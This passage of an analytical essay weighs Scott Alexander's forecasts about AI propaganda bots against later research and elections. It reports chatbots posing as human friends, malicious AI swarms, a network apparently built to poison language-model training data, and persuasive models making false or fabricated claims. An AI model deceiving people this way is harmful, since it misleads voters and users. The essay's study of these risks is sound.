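If social filters fail, Alexander expects technical ones. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, may work for a while. After that, Google or Facebook could vouch for people whose accounts show years of normal activity, or sites could charge for each account. He doesn't insist on any one method, but he argues that if bots nearly made social media unusable, companies would have strong reasons to take harsh measures and users would put up with them. He worries more about the resulting loss of privacy.

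An account fee would still work against very good bots because nobody has to recognise them. Its effectiveness depends on how many people each bot can handle. At $8 a month, roughly Twitter's price for a paid account in 2023, 1,000 bots would cost $96,000 a year, about 1% of what Acronym spent on its 2020 advertising campaign. Befriending a million people would cost $96 million a year if each bot had one target, but less than $1 million if each had 100. Alexander replies that an account messaging thousands of people would look suspicious to moderators, but a bot with 100 friends looks like a sociable person. The need for a record of normal activity is no great obstacle either, since an operator can start building one years ahead.

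In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also recommend small fees and stronger proof of identity. But they point out that millions of people have no identity documents, that attackers can hijack verified accounts and that dissidents need anonymity. They also doubt that platforms want to remove every bot, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They expect platforms to act when users start to leave, and then only to reduce manipulation to a tolerable level. This is a problem for Alexander's argument about incentives, because users won't leave over bots they haven't noticed.

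### Fear of backlash

Alexander writes that if a friend he had talked to every day for a year turned out to be a chatbot run by Pepsi, he would never buy Pepsi again. Political movements risk a similar backlash. He mentions Israel's programme of volunteer commenters, which has led people to accuse anyone who defends Israel online of belonging to it. Sponsors may therefore use chatbots openly but avoid having them pose as friends.

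This deterrent works only if somebody discovers the bot and traces it to the right sponsor. In Zurich, the fierce anger began after the researchers themselves told the moderators. The risk might still deter a company with a brand to protect, but a foreign intelligence service has less to lose. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* describes how a deputy editor at RT, a Kremlin-linked news outlet, worked with Russia's security service to create more than 1,000 fake American profiles. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may even welcome exposure, because it leaves people unsure whom to believe.

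### The advantage of established powers

News stories about propaganda bots usually feature COVID-19 misinformation, which Alexander considers close to the least likely use. Governments, social media companies and AI companies all want to suppress it. By his rough estimate, its opponents have ten times the people and a hundred times the support, so they should win the race to use the technology. He thinks the greater danger is that bots will entrench official views and drown out dissent, above all in China, where the government already pays people to post propaganda. He later added a study that a reader had sent him, in which 83.1% of bot tweets about climate change supported activism. That figure covers only the bots that researchers could identify, and it may reflect what people on Twitter were already saying.

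Better bots that are harder to detect would strengthen this argument. But the argument is hardly a reason to expect little propaganda, since it mostly changes whose propaganda people should fear. It also concerns more than misinformation, because official propaganda may be true.

Alexander's account of who holds power soon became outdated. He had named Robert F. Kennedy Jr. among the writers of anti-vaccine content, and in 2025 Kennedy became the US health secretary. Smaller groups have also become more powerful. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* argues that capable models anyone can download now let individuals create convincing false personas, and that bans on general-purpose tools can no longer do much to prevent this.

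### Scams, lost friendships and good bots

Alexander also expects most bots to promote cryptocurrency scams, as spambots already do. People rarely change their minds on major political questions, even under pressure from friends, so a bot's owner would do better to push a Ponzi scheme or improve a company's image. People can also keep only a limited number of online friends. If someone had five bot friends and followed twenty bot influencers, most of those bots would have nothing to do with politics.

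The claim that opinions are stubborn is a demand-side argument, and it holds however good the bots are. The point about crowding out is weaker, because a government that wants to influence an election would not run a Ponzi scheme instead. Even if only one bot in 25 is political, a person may still trust it as a friend.

Alexander concedes that chatbots could do harm without deceiving anyone, by making people wary of strangers online. A woman he didn't know once messaged him on Facebook, and he almost blocked her as spam, but then she mentioned his blog and they had a good conversation. Once bots can mention blogs too, he expects to block such people. Schroeder and colleagues similarly expect people to retreat into private groups, which can be safer and better run but expose them to fewer opposing views.

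Finally, Alexander argues that poor bots are little threat and that good ones would be useful as friends and debating partners. This argument assumes that bots may be excellent, but it doesn't address the false-friend scenario, in which a bot's occasional lie works because the bot is good company nearly all the time. Honest bots also can't simply cancel out dishonest ones. Schroeder and colleagues note that outrage often spreads further than civil argument, and that well-meaning operators can't ethically impersonate people.

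### Swarms and manufactured agreement

Schroeder and colleagues describe a danger that falls between Alexander's two scenarios. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal in varied words. Under their definition, the agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Russia's Internet Research Agency relied on human staff for its 2016 Twitter campaign. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back.

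A swarm of bots can make people overestimate how many others hold an opinion by joining several communities and appearing to reach that opinion independently. The bots don't need to win an argument or become anyone's close friend to do this. Mercier accepts that open vigilance is weak against this kind of repetition. Swarms could also defeat Alexander's social filters, since bots can vouch for one another.

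Chatbots might even make the supply of propaganda matter without demand for it. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the network is aimed at the programs that collect training data for language models. If that works, an article that no human wants or sees could still change what a chatbot tells people.

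Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as conditional, and real cases are hard to establish. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African countries, distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from human-led campaigns that use generative AI. Its definition requires the agents to adapt their behaviour, so counting bots does not show that swarms exist. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus cites an estimate that about one in five accounts in online conversations about major events is automated, but those accounts may only be repeating a script.

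### Companions that people choose

Alexander considered chatbots that befriend people by posing as humans, but he did not consider people who would knowingly befriend a chatbot. A May 2026 survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. Of these users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.

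Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports that 6.4% of American adults surveyed in November 2025 had felt an emotional or romantic connection with one, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Despite the title, this is fairly close to the other survey's result. According to Shimabukuro (2026), 36% of the companion users felt emotionally connected to a chatbot, which comes to about 10% of all adults.

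Filters against bots are useless here, because the user has chosen to talk to the bot. Delivery costs the sponsor nothing extra. Among companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, in the previous six months, and only 8% had used Character.AI, an app built for companionship. A few large companies could therefore influence a great many people at once, which fits Alexander's warning about established powers. His argument about backlash is also stronger here than for secret bots, because everyone knows which company to blame, although users would first have to notice a slant.

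Alexander now recommends a version of this. In *Use AI This Election*, on Astral Codex Ten, he described giving Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, an outline of his politics and asking about candidates in California's June 2026 primary. Some commenters objected that small choices in training could have enormous political effects, and that a company could pass those choices off as better advice. Another said that only about half of what Google's Gemini told a friend about one candidate's record was correct.

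Few people seem to use chatbots this way so far. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that 3% of those political conversations, or roughly one in 6,700 of all conversations, ended in advice or a recommendation. However, a slanted explanation could also influence a voter.

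### The predictions for 2030

| Prediction | Alexander's probability | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of readers have had a good friend for over a month who was, or probably was, secretly a chatbot | 95% | Readers' reports, or common sense if the answer is obvious |
| Readers' median estimate of secret bots among the Twitter accounts they follow is 5% or less | 85% | Readers' estimates |
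| The same median is 1% or less | 60% | Readers' estimates |
| AI cannot write a post as good as one at the 75th percentile of Alexander's own | 45% | Alexander's judgement |
| Humans write most of the top ten politics blogs on Substack | 90% | Substack's ranking |

Alexander's forecast about bot friends still looks likely to hold in late 2026. AI companions don't count against it, because their users know they are talking to bots. Alexander could ask his readers about bot friends in a survey like the one behind Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, which 5,975 people took. But a reader whose bot friend was perfectly convincing would answer no, so the forecast could come true even in the world that Philosophy Bear feared.

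The forecasts about Twitter also depend on what readers suspect. The 5% threshold looks likely to hold because people choose whom to follow, and many follow writers they know from elsewhere. The 1% threshold is more doubtful because Americans already guess that most of the news they see on social media is misinformation. A similar overestimate of bots would raise the median even if the number of bots stayed the same.

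Alexander thought AI was slightly more likely than not to match his writing, and the 45% chance he gave of failure now looks too high. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he expected AI to summarise evidence as well as he does within a few years, though he hated its imitations of his style. AI fails this strict test if there is even one kind of post it can't imitate, such as fiction or a book review, or if it makes more false statements than he does. In a June 2026 post that Really Duck Soup's *My AI Opinions* (2026) reproduced, he still listed a tendency to hallucinate among AI's limitations.

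Better AI writing is less likely to overturn the Substack forecast than the others, because readers often subscribe to a particular person whose career and opinions they already follow. But the forecast may become harder to judge if those people let AI draft their posts. Under Alexander's rule, blogs of uncertain authorship don't count for or against it.

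## What have experiments and elections since 2023 shown?

In 2023 both sides argued mostly from research that predated chatbots. Since then, researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with chatbots, and American campaigns have used AI in a presidential election and a midterm.

### An experiment with 77,000 people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to chat with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with the model, and then rated their agreement again. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, using one of eight strategies picked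 at random, such as telling stories, making moral appeals or presenting facts. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

| Comparison | Result | Supports the sceptics? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation against a 200-word message from the same model | Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5 | No |
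| GPT-4o's effect after a month against its immediate effect | 36–42% remained | No |
| Personalised against ordinary conversations | Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 | Yes |
| Instructions to present facts against instructions simply to persuade | 10.6 points against 8.3, or 27% more | No |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's claims when told to present facts, against other instructions | 62% accurate against 78% | No |

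The finding on personalisation supports the sceptics most strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model each participant's initial rating and reasons, training models on people's demographic and political details, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. No method added more than a point. In 2023 the sceptics had doubted that models had enough information about their users to tailor messages well, but here the models had a good deal of information and it hardly helped. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Any conversation involves some tailoring, however, because the model responds to what the person has just written. The 0.43-point gain from personalisation measures only the effect of having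 information about the person in advance.

That may be part of why conversation worked so well. The sceptics had mostly pictured AI as a cheap way to produce posts and articles, which cannot answer a reader's objections. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British experiment was far larger and found an advantage with both models it compared.

Small models can also be persuasive. Training a model with ten times the computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about 3 points more persuasive by having it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The small model was then at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

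### Do people recognise good arguments?

In the experiment, facts persuaded people better than stories or moral appeals, which seems to support Mercier's view that people can tell good arguments from bad ones. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per claim. But models that made more claims also got more of them wrong, and people were still persuaded.

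Falsehood did not in itself make AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it persuaded no better. They think the errors are probably a by-product of producing so many claims. But errors did not make the AI less persuasive either, which is a problem for Mercier. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were actually inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

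Mercier's theory is compatible with some of these results. A person can judge whether a statistic supports a conclusion without being able to judge whether the statistic is real, and few people know the figures on housing or immigration. On unfamiliar facts, open vigilance has to rely on trust in the speaker, and participants in an academic study had little reason to expect lies. So the experiments don't refute the claim about arguments, but they show that the ability to judge arguments gives people little protection from a fluent speaker with invented evidence.

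In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay describe a chatbot that talked people out of false conspiracy theories but failed to reduce belief in true ones, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. This more hopeful result suggested that models persuade better when the evidence supports their claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Thomas Costello and others in which models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories.

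### Candidates, ballot measures and real advertisements

Prior beliefs still limited how far chatbots could persuade people. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports that opponents of a less partisan Massachusetts ballot measure, on legalising psychedelic drugs, moved by nearly 15 points.

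Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in ordinary campaigns, where persuasion worked better on ballot measures than on candidates. This pattern fits the demand-side view well, but it fits less well with the results from Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points even though the arguments were about candidates. Americans may have had unusually settled opinions of Trump and Harris. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so they changed their minds despite the warning.

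Kalla has since compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition was 20 percentage points higher than in a control group after a chatbot argued for it, and 13.5 points higher after an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the differences were 13.6 points for the chatbot and 5.9 for the advertisement, but the advertisement figure came from an earlier study because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page. These figures measure differences in the share of people who supported each policy, so they look larger than shifts on a 100-point scale.

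The comparison favours the chatbots in that their median conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which takes much more of a voter's time than an advertisement. The study also complicates the finding about facts. Chen and colleagues used the British experiment's instructions to present facts, and in their first study these slightly increased the effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's from 17 points to 13.

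### Lasting effects and real actions

A change of opinion is of little use to a campaign if it fades before election day. The longest follow-up so far comes from the 2026 experiments that compared AI with human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the debaters, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can write. In September 2026 they contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

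A shift of 1.9 points from a single chat of about 14 minutes is still remarkable for political campaigning. But most of the effect had faded, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

AI persuasion affects actions differently from opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions under their own names after talking to a chatbot. In the second of two studies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures, and presenting facts about the issue was the least effective strategy for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among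 those who had not.

This result is a problem for anyone who finds the demand-side view reassuring, because the chatbot only had to get people to act on a belief they already held. A petition for nuclear disarmament is fairly harmless, but the same technique might work on people who already suspect that an election was stolen. Signing takes a minute, and the researchers do not claim that their results extend to more demanding acts.

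### Forced exposure

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay accept that chatbots can persuade, but their main reply to such experiments is that the participants were paid to talk to them. A campaign has to find its voters, get their attention and hold it for several minutes despite everything else on their phones. Simon and Altay cite an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which concluded that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand than persuasion by chatbot. People can also close the chat, and those who dislike what a chatbot tells them may learn to distrust it, as conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia.

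Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree. They wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would sustain long political discussions with AI outside a survey. The petition study had the same limitation, since its participants were paid to take part, even though they signed voluntarily.

The best evidence on people who aren't paid to listen comes from political campaigns, which have begun texting voters with chatbots that can reply. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a Democratic-aligned group hired the firm Convos to message more than a million voters. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, this produced more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group targeted voters it had identified as undecided and that the chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant.

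That is about one conversation for every hundred voters. If each conversation moved the voter by 10 points, roughly as in the paid experiments, the average effect across everyone who got a text would be 0.1 points. That is about the same as the tiny effect Kalla and Broockman found for letters and phone calls. The candidate won easily, but without a control group, nobody can say what the texts contributed.

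Another vendor, Vector Political, gave higher figures in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). It said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By that estimate, between one person in 200 and one in 50 has a conversation as long as those in the experiments. Because these people chose to reply, many may already have been interested or decided. But such a campaign is cheap to repeat, and a chatbot can talk to all of them at once.

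### Chatbots that people already consult

Texting strangers may be the wrong comparison, because more than a billion people now use chatbots by choice and no campaign has to pay for their attention. If they ask a chatbot about politics, they are choosing to see the answer, so the problem of forced exposure doesn't arise.

So far, most chatbot users seem to be asking about things other than elections. Pew Research Center found in October 2026 that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information on that year's election. Surveys that asked broader questions found higher shares. In February, 13% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots for news. In a May poll of registered voters, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, though people often don't follow through on their plans. Verasight's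 *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reported that 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics and that 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.

What people ask AI for also matters. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 4.3 million publicly shared conversations from 2023 to 2025. A minority were about politics, and most of those were practical, such as requests for an explanation, a summary or a translation. Someone who asks for a summary of a ballot measure hasn't asked to hear only one side, but may be less wary than a study participant who knows the AI is meant to persuade.

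If each person in that 8% had been moved 4 points in the same direction, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.3 points, which could decide a very close race. For that to happen, the large chatbots would have to favor the same side and argue as hard as the ones that researchers had instructed to persuade. More people see AI summaries at the top of their search results, which surveys of chatbot use do not capture, but these summaries are closer to the static messages that persuaded less.

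As with AI companions, a few large companies control most of the access to the billion users. The counter-reply is therefore a good reason to worry about those companies, or about governments that can pressure them, but a much weaker reason to expect more influence from the troll farms and fringe websites that worried people in 2023.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who had argued that the hard part of misinformation was distributing it, examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024, a year in which commentators had predicted that AI would wreck elections. About half of the deepfakes were not meant to deceive anyone. They judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, and that demand explained more about misinformation than supply did. A contributor to *WIRED*, which had compiled the cases,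 objected in a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that the collection could include only fakes that somebody had recognised as AI, so the best ones would be missing. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to measure how much AI content there was, though a fake that changed an election would probably have attracted some scrutiny.

By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using AI openly. Researchers at Wesleyan University looked for AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for deepfakes. They had found 33 by May. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By early October the researchers had found 220, with over $137 million spent. All these figures are undercounts. The AI advertisements identified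 by early September accounted for less than 3% of spending on political advertising, which Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put at almost $3 billion by 9 August.

The spending on AI advertisements mostly shows that they needed ordinary, paid distribution, as the sceptics had said. An advertisement made with AI may also be truthful. NPR judged in November 2026 that the AI advertisements had not swayed voters.

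In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an Iranian operation had placed nearly 100 invented stories in real news outlets. This case is harder for the sceptics to explain. Simon and Altay had argued in *Don't Panic Yet* that AI can make a false story look better but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. The operation avoided this limit by using the outlets' credibility. Readers who checked the source, as Mercier expects them to, would have found a real newspaper or website and been reassured.

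Governments planted stories in foreign newspapers long before AI, and a planted story may go unread. But AI may let them cheaply offer editors many plausible articles until some are published. If so, supply still matters, because it affects what overworked editors publish. The articles then reach the outlets' existing audiences, largely regardless of demand for misinformation.

### Why election results are weak evidence

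Nobody can rerun the 2026 midterms without AI for comparison, so observers have to look for something unusual in the results, and a small effect would not stand out. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, too large to detect AI persuading three voters in every thousand to switch sides. Yet that shift would reverse any two-candidate race with a margin below 0.6 points. Both parties can also use AI, and their effects could cancel out in the vote totals.

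The absence of a visible effect therefore counts against some predictions more than others. People who forecast a "tech-enabled Armageddon", a phrase Simon and Altay quote, were wrong about 2024, because everyone would have seen it. People who expect AI to shift the vote by a few tenths of a percentage point have no reason to change their minds, since the elections would look much the same with or without such a small effect. Only an experiment could settle that smaller claim. For example, a campaign could randomly choose which voters its chatbot contacts, then compare how the two groups vote.

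Some harms would not appear in vote counts, because people who stop believing real recordings can still vote as they did before. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford said that Americans were losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI was making this worse. Trust had been falling for years before people could make deepfakes at home, so it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to the decline.
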